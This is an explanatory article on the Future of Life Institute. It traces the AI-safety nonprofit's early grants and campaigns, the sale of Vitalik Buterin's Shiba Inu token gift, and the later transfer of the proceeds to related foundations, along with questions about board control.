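# The Future of Life Institute's Shiba Inu Donation and Its Policy Advocacy

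## What was the Future of Life Institute before 2021?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from advanced artificial intelligence. It gives grants, publishes open letters, runs advertising campaigns and lobbies in Brussels, Washington and the US states. Most of the money for this work came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In May 2021 he gave FLI a very large holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency named after a breed of dog. FLI, which had started 2021 with $2.4 million, later valued the gift at $665.8 million.

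Five people founded FLI in 2014. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became its president. The other founders were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, later a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, later a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. FLI held its launch event at MIT in May 2014, according to the timeline in its *Our history*. At first Krakovna coordinated a group of volunteers, according to FLI's *About us*.

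Tegmark made the case for the organisation in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). People learned to handle fire by making mistakes with it, but he thought planning ahead was the better strategy for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and a future strong AI, because the first serious mistake might also be the last. The most extreme dangers of this kind are called existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In practice, the institute gave priority to AI, followed by nuclear war. It did much less on biotechnology, making some contacts with researchers in 2015 and having a page of educational material on its website in 2018.

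### Puerto Rico, Musk's money and the first grants

FLI held its first conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, and Tallinn paid for all of it. The 79 participants included AI researchers from universities and companies as well as specialists in economics, law and ethics. The meeting produced a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which more than 8,600 people eventually signed. Within days Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, promised $10 million for a research programme along those lines. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the press release, which the robotics site Robohub carried as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015).

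Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that followed the competition closely, explained that Musk's share of the first round was capped at $6 million and that FLI had to pay it out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A two-year project would leave its share of the third year's money unspent, so the selection panel could hardly use the full $6 million if it picked any projects shorter than three years. Open Philanthropy's staff also thought that good proposals would go unfunded, and the grantmaker added $1,186,000 of its own. Dario Amodei, an Open Philanthropy adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel.

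Almost 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and in July 2015 FLI chose 37. By far the largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre on AI strategy led by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The others ranged from $20,000 to $342,727. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, received the second-largest grant for work on value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. Other teams studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, or what "meaningful human control" of a weapon would require. FLI's published figures for the round's total differ. It announced $7.1 million in its 2015 report, the individual grants listed there add up to $6.7 million, and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page now gives $6.5 million.

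FLI planned to keep the remaining $4 million of Musk's programme for whichever areas proved most promising. A second round in 2018 focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) describes $2 million from Musk for ten projects, after 181 teams had requested a total of $47 million. The two rounds therefore account for at most about $8 million of the $10 million.

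By the end of 2016, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the grants and 87 workshops that grant recipients had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is more useful than these counts of activity for assessing what the grants achieved. It identifies four projects that Open Philanthropy's staff thought particularly likely to help the field grow. The staff thought nine more were good enough that they might have funded them directly, and unlikely to have happened otherwise. Eight grants had gone to people within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and the staff suspected that these people would have done similar work anyway. They had also become more worried about academics describing their existing research as AI safety to get funding. Open Philanthropy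 had paid for part of the round and held these views with low confidence, but it is plausible that perhaps a third of the projects were clearly worthwhile, in a field that had barely existed before.

The same review reports that a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic research, contacted Russell partly because of the Puerto Rico letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. This matters for judging what money bought FLI later, because an open letter costs almost nothing to publish and this one seems to have had some effect on how a government agency described what it would fund.

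Open Philanthropy also had reservations about FLI as an organisation. Its staff praised how quickly FLI had organised the conference and the quality of the attendees, but they called the all-volunteer model "somewhat risky". The schedule was tight, some applicants did not understand the rules, and there were fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI's information had implied.

### Principles, letters and a film about killer drones

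FLI held its second big conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The 146 participants included Musk, the Google co-founder Larry Page, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and many leading AI researchers. They debated and edited a draft list of principles for AI development and kept 23, which became the Asilomar AI Principles. More than 1,200 AI researchers had signed them by the time of the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018). In the report, Tegmark wrote that the Puerto Rico letter was written "in vague terms", whereas the new principles had "real teeth". He meant that the principles, though not binding on signatories, explicitly mentioned superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability across most tasks), existential risk and AI that improves itself.

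FLI had its first success with legislators in August 2018, when the California State Legislature unanimously passed a measure endorsing the principles. FLI had worked on it with Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly. The measure was a concurrent resolution, which states the opinion of both chambers without creating legal duties, although FLI's annual report calls it a "new law".

FLI campaigned longest on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In July 2015 Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, presented an open letter, written with FLI and others, that called for a ban on offensive weapons of this kind. By the end of the year over 22,000 people had signed it, including more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers. In 2017 FLI supported Walsh on another letter, from over 130 leaders of AI companies to the United Nations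 body that discusses limits on particular conventional weapons.

In November 2017, FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film it made with Russell about a near future in which autonomous weapons are cheap, common and very hard to stop. Russell showed it at a side event during a UN meeting in Geneva, and FLI estimated that it drew 60 million views within a few months. The film came out of a modest outreach and education budget of roughly half a million dollars, or 26% of FLI's 2017 spending, which covered all such work, including its website.

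The following year, more than 240 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, and over 3,100 individuals pledged to take no part in developing, making, trading or using such weapons. With FLI's help, Walsh also led a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that was planning an AI weapons laboratory with an arms company. The university backed down in less than a week and promised to do no research on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. The European Parliament cited the pledge and FLI's earlier letters in a resolution calling for a ban. No ban followed, and in his message for the 2018 report, Tegmark wrote that the UN effort to limit the weapons had "collapsed".

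The nuclear work followed a similar pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) says that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted in 2016, with FLI's help, to pull its $1 billion pension fund out of companies that produce nuclear weapons. In 2017 FLI collected signatures from over 3,700 scientists for a UN treaty banning the weapons, and 122 countries voted to adopt it. Tegmark and his colleagues hoped that stigma would eventually shrink the arsenals. But in *Future of Life Institute*, the write-up of a $100,000 grant made in March 2016, Open Philanthropy staff guessed that the link between successful divestment and wider attitudes to nuclear policy would be weak. FLI had budgeted about $100,000 for that year's campaign, nearly half of it for part-time student organisers.

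In 2017 FLI also began giving an annual Future of Life Award to people who had done humanity a great service without proper recognition. The first, worth $50,000, went to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear weapon from his submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### What the accounts show

FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It pays no federal income tax on its charitable income, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. It may lobby within limits but may not take part in election campaigns.

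A charity of FLI's size has to file a public Form 990 with the US tax authority every year, covering its income, spending, grants, pay and lobbying. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page in the news organisation's nonprofit database, gives the main figures for each year.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $201,329 | $22,410 | $178,919 |
| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 | $581,519 |
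| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 | $1,159,596 |
| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 | $1,513,421 |
| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 | $1,241,906 |
| 2019 | $2,383,219 | $1,278,585 | $2,346,541 |
| 2020 | $482,479 | $468,809 | $2,360,211 |

Over the seven years, FLI took in $13.5 million, about a fiftieth of the value it later put on Buterin's gift. Most of its spending went to researchers. By its own breakdown, AI research made up between 61% and 89% of spending in each year from 2015 to 2018, and FLI funded its letters, films and UN visits from the rest.

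FLI's annual report for 2015 gives spending of $2.9 million, but its Form 990 for that year gives $1.7 million. A donor-advised fund may explain the difference. This is an account at a sponsoring charity, which legally owns the donated money, while the account holder recommends where the grants should go. FLI made its early grants with the help of such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. If the foundation paid some of the researchers itself, those payments would not appear among FLI's own expenses, but neither document confirms that this happened. The two sets of figures roughly agree from 2016 to 2018.

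None of the officers drew a salary in any of these years. ProPublica's figures show no other wages either, although FLI's 2016 report mentions "a very small group of full-time employees" and Open Philanthropy put the yearly cost of a two-person communications staff at about $150,000. FLI may have paid its staff as contractors, whose fees go under a different heading on the form.

FLI had no endowment, which is money an organisation keeps invested so that the returns can fund its work over many years. Its investment income in 2020 was $654. The $2.36 million it held at the end of that year would have lasted five years at the 2020 rate of spending, but under ten months at the 2018 rate. It also relied on a few donors. In 2016, its best year for revenue, it received 143 donations, and only eight donors gave $5,000 or more. Open Philanthropy lists its general-support grant to FLI for 2020 at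 $176,000, equal to more than a third of FLI's revenue that year.

FLI did not name Buterin among the donors it thanked in its reports for 2015 to 2018. He was born in Russia in 1994, grew up in Canada, and at nineteen published the proposal for Ethereum, a shared public ledger on which anyone can run programs and issue new currencies. He worries that AI could replace humans as the dominant species on Earth, and in 2017 he donated ether, Ethereum's currency, worth $763,970 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That nonprofit had won $250,000 in FLI's first grant round for work on aligning superintelligence with human interests.

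## How did a gift of Shiba Inu tokens become several hundred million dollars?

A person or group using the name Ryoshi created the Shiba Inu token (SHIB) on the Ethereum network in August 2020. SHIB is a memecoin, a joke currency whose price depends mostly on attention. Its makers promoted it as a rival to Dogecoin, an older memecoin with the same dog as its mascot. Ryoshi created one quadrillion (a million billion) tokens, put about half of them into a trading pool where people could buy them, and sent the rest to Buterin, who had not bought or asked for them.

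Anyone who knows an Ethereum address can send tokens to it, and the owner cannot refuse them. Ryoshi explained the choice of Buterin in a "woofpaper", a parody of the white papers that usually introduce new cryptocurrencies. The theory was that Shiba would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin did not sell (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*). The makers could also advertise that Ethereum's co-founder owned half the supply. The cryptocurrency trader Eric Wall said in DL News' *Vitalik's $1bn crypto maze* that many projects had tried the same trick, hoping Buterin would lend a coin legitimacy by doing anything at all with it.

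The token's price then rose by nearly 900% in two weeks and peaked on 10 May 2021, as big exchanges such as Binance began to list it, according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021). At the peak, a million tokens cost $37.91, and half the supply was worth about $19 billion on paper.

### From a closet in Canada to two charities

Buterin wanted to get rid of the tokens before the bubble burst. He had previously sold unsolicited tokens quickly from a wallet connected to the internet, but Ryoshi had sent the SHIB to his cold wallet, whose private key (the secret number that authorises payments) he kept offline. He told the story in a March 2026 post on X, which Malwa (2026) summarised in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI...*. Buterin rang his stepmother in Canada and asked her to read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet.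 Adding it to a second 78-digit number, on a paper he carried in his backpack, apparently gave the key, so a thief would have needed both papers.

He also bought a $200 laptop to set up a new cold wallet. He moved his other funds there, an estimated $1.3 billion, and left the SHIB in the old one.

On 12 May Buterin sold some of his dog-themed tokens for ether and gave the ether away. The largest gift, 13,292 ether or about $50 million, went to GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective charities. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens* also lists 1,050 ether for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had supported in 2017, and 1,000 for the Methuselah Foundation, which works on extending human life. The same day he sent more than 50 trillion SHIB to the India Covid Crypto Relief Fund, known as Crypto Relief.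 Press estimates of its paper value ranged from $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *How Effective Altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate* credits effective altruists with encouraging him, but the evidence is thin. Greg Colbourn, one of the people it quotes, was unsure whether they could claim credit, but thought they "might well have had some influence". Buterin did tell the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he fully identified as an effective altruist when he got the tokens.

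SHIB's price fell 33% after the donation, reducing the tokens' combined market value by nearly $4 billion. It is hard to say how much of this the donation caused. Buterin had just been selling, holders could now expect the Indian fund to sell far more, and ether also fell 10% over the same 24 hours. Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, two other joke currencies that he had sold and given away, fell even more.

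Late on Sunday 16 May, Buterin destroyed 90% of his remaining SHIB by sending it to an address that nobody can spend from. He wrote in a note attached to a transaction that he did not want to be "a locus of power of that kind". He promised the other 10% to a charity that was "not yet decided", but that would share Crypto Relief's aim of preventing large-scale loss of life and take a longer view. The NZ Herald reports that he destroyed 410.2 trillion tokens, so the remaining 10% was about 45.6 trillion.

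FLI was very probably that charity. It fits the description and received its gift in the same month. If FLI received all 45.6 trillion tokens, the $665.8 million it reported works out at $14.61 per million tokens, close to the market price of about $16 on 17 May. FLI had shown Buterin a roadmap that covered the risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and what he called "pro-peace and pro-epistemics initiatives", meaning work to prevent war and help people find out what is true. Buterin said in 2026 that he had sold what he could and split the rest evenly between Crypto Relief and FLI. That is roughly right for the tokens he gave away, but it leaves out the much larger amount he destroyed.

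### Why a seller cannot get the quoted price

Press reports usually value a cryptocurrency holding by multiplying the number of tokens by the latest price. This can be very misleading for a large holding of a thinly traded token, because the latest price comes from a recent, often small, trade and is a poor guide to what anyone would pay for the next trillion tokens. A seller also needs to know the market's depth, the amount that buyers will take at or near the current price. A big sale uses up the highest bids, and the remaining tokens must then go to buyers who offer less. Traders call the resulting fall in price the sale's price impact.

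On Uniswap, the platform where Ryoshi had placed the other half of the supply, selling many tokens at once lowers their price, so the seller receives less than the quoted value. A basic Uniswap pool contains two currencies, and its software sets the price so that the product of their quantities stays the same after every trade, apart from a small fee. If a pool holds 1 million tokens and $1 million, the quoted price is $1, and another 1 million tokens appear to be worth $1 million. If someone sells all of those tokens at once, the pool ends up with 2 million tokens and must keep $500,000 to preserve the product. The seller receives the other $500,000, half the quoted value, and the price falls to 25 cents.

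A person who sells *s* tokens into a pool of *x* tokens and *y* dollars receives *y* × *s* / (*x* + *s*). In the same example, someone with 9 million tokens would seem to have $9 million at the price before the sale, but would receive $900,000 for them. No sale could bring in more than the $1 million in the pool.

A patient seller can do much better than this, because new buyers arrive between sales and several exchanges together have more depth than one. But a seller known to hold a huge stake can frighten buyers away or prompt other holders to sell first. Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the SHIB market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion tokens. He advised the Indian fund to sell slowly and expected it to receive much less than the headline figure.

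Buterin was even more pessimistic. "After you sell $1 million worth you're gonna crash it," he said on a podcast in June 2021, when he put the paper value of his dog tokens at $7 billion. In his 2026 post, he recalled expecting FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million from its share. The podcast makes that recollection more believable, because he was calling the market very illiquid within weeks of the gift. His belief that nobody could turn more than a small fraction of the tokens into money may also help explain why he was willing to destroy tokens with a paper value of $6.7 billion.

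### How the Indian fund sold its tokens

Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Polygon, had started Crypto Relief in April 2021, during a COVID wave that was killing more than 4,000 people a day in India. The fund let Wintermute, a British trading firm, sell the SHIB "at cost", which it did in several tranches on both conventional exchanges and decentralised ones like Uniswap. Wintermute's chief executive, Evgeny Gaevoy, thought the firm could recover at most about half of the SHIB's paper value and saw the job partly as a test of its trading algorithms.

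The sale brought in $463.9 million, according to a transfer receipt seen by DL News, which valued the gift at $1.02 billion. The money arrived as USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. The fund received only about 45% of the gift's estimated value because markets were thin, but that was still far more than Buterin had thought possible. He had probably underestimated how many people would keep buying a token that was suddenly famous, partly because of him.

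The money came from those buyers, since Buterin had paid nothing for the tokens and neither charity produced anything that the market was buying. Some existing holders were furious, and one complained on the fund's Discord server that people were watching their life savings melt. Crypto Relief's organisers said publicly that they wanted to avoid harming small investors, which gave them another reason to sell gradually.

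Crypto Relief had trouble spending the money because Indian law restricts donations from abroad. By early 2023 it had given only $58 million to 60 organisations working on relief, including $15 million to UNICEF for vaccinations, and about $274 million was still in its cryptocurrency wallets. CoinDesk's *Buterin to Use Returned $100M From SHIB Donation for COVID Projects Worldwide* (2022) reported that a further $100 million had gone back to Buterin because he could put it into riskier projects faster. He spent it on COVID and pandemic research through his own fund, Balvi.

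### What is known about FLI's sale

Far less is public about how FLI sold its share. FLI's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes "a large and unconditional donation" that serves partly as an endowment, and its *Finances* page has similar wording. Neither states when or how the tokens were sold, or names a broker. It is unknown whether Wintermute or another firm handled the sales.

According to Intellispect, a website that republishes figures from tax returns, FLI had four employees and paid $191,276 in salaries in 2021, so it seems unlikely that its own staff handled a sale of this size alone. But FLI reported only $78,046 in investment management fees that year. Whoever sold the tokens may have charged very little, taken their payment out of the sale price, or been paid out of the $1.5 million FLI spent on unspecified outside services.

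By the end of 2021, FLI had $78.0 million in cash and savings and $335.0 million in securities that do not trade on public exchanges. It had another $123.9 million under "other assets", a catch-all heading that could include cryptocurrency. FLI had therefore probably sold most of the gift within about seven months. It reported a loss on its asset sales for the year, which suggests that it sold mainly before October, when SHIB rallied and passed its May peak. If it had waited until then, it could have sold for much more than the value it had put on the gift. But nobody could have known this in May, and a charity with nearly all its wealth in a memecoin had good reason to sell early.

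### Reconciling the figures

Public sources give several values for the gift. FLI disclosed it as €603 million in a 2023 filing with the EU's transparency register. Few people noticed until Politico published *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024), in which FLI's spokesperson, Ben Cumming, said the gift's value "ultimately came to" $665.8 million. The two figures agree at an exchange rate of about $1.10 to the euro, which is close to the 2023 rate. In May 2021 a euro cost over $1.20, so FLI seems to have converted the dollar value when it made the filing.

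The tax return indicates that Cumming's figure of $665.8 million is what FLI judged the tokens to be worth when it received them, though his wording could suggest that FLI sold them for that amount. The return lists $665,882,523 of noncash contributions, which matches his figure, and reports the loss on asset sales separately. Donors also gave about $4.6 million in cash, bringing total contributions for the year to $670.5 million.

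ProPublica lists the losses on asset sales for both years. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, which FLI submitted to the German parliament's lobbying register, also includes the 2022 losses on investments FLI had not sold.

| | Amount | Left after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Noncash gifts in 2021, mainly SHIB | $665.9 million | $665.9 million |
| Cash gifts in 2021 | $4.6 million | $670.5 million |
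| Loss on asset sales in 2021 | −$123.6 million | $547.0 million |
| Loss on asset sales in 2022 | −$90.0 million | $457.0 million |
| Other investment losses in 2022 | −$60.8 million | $396.1 million |

The table leaves out FLI's spending, the few million dollars it earned in interest and dividends, and the $2.4 million it already had. The fuller statement shows that about $396 million was left after the losses, compared with the $457 million implied by the tax returns' figures for asset sales alone. FLI passed most of the $396 million to other organisations in 2022.

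The 2021 loss probably came mostly from SHIB. If all of it did, and FLI sold all its tokens that year, the sales brought in about $542 million, 19% less than the tokens were worth when they arrived. Crypto Relief lost 55% by the same measure, but that comparison favors FLI because Crypto Relief's tokens arrived when the price was higher. It is fairer to compare the proceeds per million tokens, which would have averaged about $11.90 for FLI, against about $9.15 for Crypto Relief. FLI's average would be higher either because it timed its sales better or because some of its tokens were still unsold at the end of the year.

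The 2022 losses are harder to trace because the accounts do not itemise them, FLI had investments other than SHIB by then, and markets fell almost everywhere. FLI lost a total of $150.8 million on its investments, or 28% of its net assets at the start of the year. US shares lost about a fifth of their value that year and the largest cryptocurrencies lost well over half, so FLI may still have had a good deal of cryptocurrency when the year began. By December it had only $28,400 in digital assets.

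In March 2026, when he was also criticising FLI's direction, Buterin said FLI had managed to cash out about $500 million. Malwa reports that he described a similar result for Crypto Relief's half. The two organisations' records, which show $542 million and $463.9 million, support his account. Together they turned the tokens into about $1 billion.

FLI thus received at least twenty times what Buterin says he expected. He chose it as a suitable recipient for perhaps $25 million, which would already have been about ten times its savings, but he never decided to give it half a billion. He also set no conditions that might have limited how FLI could use a larger sum. FLI recorded all of its $537.1 million in net assets at the end of 2021 as free of donor restrictions.

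## Where is the money now, and who controls it?

FLI now has very little of the money. In 2022 it gave $372.7 million to other organisations, almost half of it to recipients whose names are not in the available records. The largest named recipient was the Lightcone Foundation, a new charity with four of FLI's five directors on its board. Since 2024 the foundation has paid for nearly all of FLI's work. (It has no connection with Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong.)

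### The transfers of 2022

FLI spent $16.1 million in 2021, 34 times as much as in 2020. Intellispect lists $10 million of that as a grant to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the sponsor of the donor-advised fund FLI had used for its early grants. FLI still ended 2021 with $537.2 million in assets and almost no debts. A year later, its net assets (assets minus debts) were $11.6 million. The table combines FLI's accounts in the German lobbying register with the recipients listed in its tax return.

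| 2022 | Amount | Net assets after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | | $537.1 million |
| Investment losses | −$150.8 million | $386.2 million |
| Interest, dividends and donations | +$4.4 million | $390.6 million |
| FLI's own programmes and administration | −$6.3 million | $384.3 million |
| Grant to the Lightcone Foundation | −$162.6 million | $221.7 million |
| Grant to the Future of Life Foundation | −$25.0 million | $196.7 million |
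| Three smaller named grants | −$4.2 million | $192.4 million |
| Grants with no named recipient | −$180.9 million | $11.6 million |

FLI's Form 990s list its grants to US organisations, with the recipient, amount and purpose of each. Kindora, a website for fundraisers, reproduces these lists but dates nearly every grant 2025, although the grants come from at least three years. Grantable, a similar site, gives the number of grants in each year and how much the total changed between 2023 and 2024. Only one way of sorting Kindora's list by year fits Grantable's figures. It puts five grants in 2022, including the ones to Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation, and a further $6.5 million for Lightcone in 2023.

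The recipients' tax returns confirm the two big grants. Lightcone's return, republished on the website Siviq, shows $162,587,667 from a related organisation in 2022, which matches the grant to the dollar. The nonprofit database Cause IQ lists $25,025,000 in contributions to the Future of Life Foundation, which also began in 2022. The foundation spent nothing that year and had no employees. Its stated purpose is to develop and support institutions that steer technology away from large-scale risks.

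The Future of Life Foundation earned only $10,877 on its $25 million by 31 December, and Lightcone earned about $755,000 on a much larger sum, so FLI probably made both transfers late in the year. If so, most of the year's investment losses happened while FLI still held the money.

The Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2022 mentions none of this. It lists $4.4 million in spending for the year, just over 1% of the $379.0 million in spending recorded in the accounts. The $4.4 million appears under the heading "Expenditures for FLI activities", which could justify leaving out transfers to related bodies. But the report also describes Buterin's gift as serving partly as an endowment, so a reader would naturally assume that FLI still had the money.

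### The $180.9 million with no named recipient

After the grants to Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation, $185.1 million of the 2022 total remains. The three smaller grants account for $4.2 million of that: $2.95 million to the Improve the News Foundation, $1.1 million to launch a conservation project called Wise Ancestors, and $161,865 towards an AI fellowship programme. That leaves $180.9 million, which is more than FLI gave Lightcone and about a third of what it had at the start of the year.

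FLI's accounts list the whole $372.7 million as grants to charitable organisations, so the money apparently went to charities. It did not go to Lightcone or the Future of Life Foundation that year, since their returns show only the amounts already counted. The Beneficial AI Foundation, another related charity, is unlikely to hold it, because that foundation had only $721,000 in assets in 2024, according to Grantable.

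Kindora is unlikely to have left out grants that FLI made in securities, because its figure for Lightcone includes $112.6 million of securities. The recipient may have been abroad. Every recipient on Kindora's list is in the United States, and US charities report foreign grants on a separate schedule, which gives the region and purpose of each grant but not the recipient's name. FLI's related organisations now include Future of Life Europe and Future of Life Asia, but nothing in the accounts connects either with this money. The databases may also have missed an entry.

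An outsider therefore cannot tell whether FLI's directors still control the $180.9 million or whether it is permanently out of their control. None of this is evidence of misuse.

### How the Lightcone Foundation pays for FLI

Lightcone is a pool of investments with a board and no staff. At the end of 2022 it had $147.7 million, including $129.5 million in publicly traded securities, $11.6 million in private companies not named in the return, and $6.5 million in hedge funds. Three of the directors reported spending an hour a week on it, and Tallinn reported six minutes.

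Lightcone is a supporting organisation, which is a slightly unusual legal form. US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, must pay out about 5% of their investments each year, pay a small tax on investment income, and in practice cannot lobby. A charity usually avoids this status by showing that it has support from many donors, which is difficult after a single gift of $665.8 million. A supporting organisation does not have to pass that test, but it must exist to support another public charity and have close legal ties to it. Lightcone qualifies because the same people control it and the charity it supports.

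Formally, that charity is the Future of Life Foundation rather than FLI. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that FLI is now a supporting organisation too, and its mission statement, which Grantable takes from its tax return, lists supporting the Future of Life Foundation first. FLI, founded in 2014, therefore formally exists to support a foundation that its own directors set up eight years later. FLI does not explain this structure in these documents, but tax rules may be part of the reason, since an organisation that lobbies has good reason to avoid becoming a private foundation.

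Lightcone gives FLI investments, which FLI sells when it needs cash. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* record $4.25 million of donated investments in 2023 and $21.05 million in 2024. Kindora's page about Lightcone lists two grants to FLI in exactly those amounts, but dates both to 2026.

| Year | From Lightcone | Other donations | FLI's total spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
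| 2021 | – | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | – | $21,898 | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.25 million | $624,714 | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.05 million | $86,620 | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $36,821 | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

FLI's finances for 2024 are easy to misunderstand. Its website gives that year's income from "individual and new donors" as $85,000, but its Form 990, as ProPublica reproduces it, reports contributions of $21,136,620. Subtracting Lightcone's $21,050,000 leaves $86,620, close to the website's figure. The website adds that FLI covered the gap between income and spending "out of our endowment". "Endowment" fairly describes Lightcone's purpose, but the endowment belongs to Lightcone, a separate charity that the page does not name.

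The same subtraction for 2023 leaves $624,714. FLI declared that amount as its income in the EU's transparency register, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center. One person gave $600,000 of that income. FLI also made its second grant to Lightcone that year, for $6.5 million, which was more than the $4.25 million it got back. FLI's other spending in 2023 was $9.8 million.

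FLI spent more than two and a half times as much in 2025 as in 2024. It gave $26.7 million in grants and spent $17.6 million on its other programmes, including $5.8 million on marketing and communications. Lightcone provided $45.2 million, and the auditors noted that one donor accounted for 99% of revenue. FLI ended the year with $5.7 million in total assets, including $2.9 million in cash, and the cash would cover about three weeks of spending at that rate. FLI could not keep operating at close to this size if Lightcone stopped funding it.

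It is harder to say how long Lightcone can continue. Kindora lists an unlabeled figure of $174.4 million for it, apparently its total assets at the end of 2024. That would be more than it had two years earlier, despite grants of about $46 million in between. FLI's second grant explains $6.5 million of the difference, and strong stock markets in 2023 and 2024 could explain most of the rest. The 2025 grant to FLI would have left about $129 million, before any investment returns or other grants. This would cover slightly less than three more years at the 2025 level.

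Some of the money, $30.75 million, has gone to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. FLI gave $10 million in 2021, and Lightcone gave $10 million in 2022 for a donor-advised fund and another $10.75 million over the next two years. Lightcone reported that it "closely advises and monitors" how the money is distributed, but the fund's grants do not have to appear in FLI's or Lightcone's tax returns. This probably explains why the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists grants by "amount recommended", and why most of those recipients are missing from FLI's own grant schedule for that year.

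### Who controls it

FLI's 2024 tax return lists as its board the same five people who founded the organisation ten years earlier. All of them except Krakovna made up Lightcone's board in 2022: Tegmark (president), Aguirre (secretary), Chita-Tegmark (treasurer) and Tallinn. Aguirre is also president of the Future of Life Foundation, and Chita-Tegmark is its treasurer. By 2025 Aguirre, FLI's executive director, sat on the boards of seven other nonprofits, including Lightcone, the Future of Life Foundation and Wise Ancestors.

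The same few people can therefore decide how much Lightcone gives FLI and how FLI spends it. Lightcone has no members or shareholders, and nobody outside the board elects its directors or has to approve their decisions. Boards that choose their own successors are common among US charities, but most charities also depend on donors who can stop giving. FLI received only $36,821 from such donors in 2025. Regulators can act if directors break the law, and auditors check the accounts, but neither decides whether a campaign is a good use of the money.

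Lightcone's return discloses that its president and treasurer "have a family relationship". It counts only one of the four directors as independent, without naming that person. The independent director was very probably Tallinn, since FLI paid the other three in 2022.

FLI paid none of its officers a salary before 2021, when Aguirre received $62,118. In 2022 it paid Tegmark $466,421, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827, together almost half of what it spent on salaries that year. Aguirre's pay rose to $474,839 in 2024, plus $38,783 in other compensation. That year Tegmark received nothing from FLI and $457,840 from a related organisation not named in ProPublica's summary. FLI's return listed him as working 16 hours a week for the institute, but the related organisation may have paid him for other work as well.

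In 2025 FLI paid one director $470,826 through its payroll and a director $333,185 in consulting fees. Neither recipient's name appears in the accounts, although the first amount is close to Aguirre's usual salary. Both amounts are high for a charity of FLI's size but well below what senior people earn at the AI companies FLI wants regulated. FLI could reasonably argue that it has to pay more than an ordinary charity.

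Directors also have ties to some of the grant recipients. FLI and Lightcone have together given about $16.3 million to the Improve the News Foundation, a news project that Tegmark started. The Wise Ancestors grants went to a project that now has Aguirre on its board. Someone without a personal connection should judge whether the work is worth the money, and a board this small has few such people. A shared director does not make a grant a bad one, though, and a founder may know better than anyone what a project needs.

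FLI publishes its conflict-of-interest policy on its website. Lightcone also has a policy and reported finding no conflicts in 2022. ProPublica notes that FLI's return for that year did report transactions with insiders or their relatives, without describing them. The tax form covers many such dealings, including ordinary ones, so the entry may have been harmless.

### Independence from donors and from AI companies

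Buterin has no control over the money. FLI describes his gift as unconditional and says he has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making". FLI's own accounts show no donor restrictions, but Lightcone recorded all of its net assets as restricted by the donor. FLI made all of the contributions Lightcone received in 2022, so FLI's board probably set those restrictions when it transferred the money, though Lightcone's return does not explain them.

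FLI also refuses donations from Big Tech and from companies trying to build AGI. Buterin's gift makes this much easier, and it lets FLI criticise these companies without risking its funding. Few organisations working on AI policy have this freedom. The rule covers only donations, so it does not stop a director from owning part of one of these companies.

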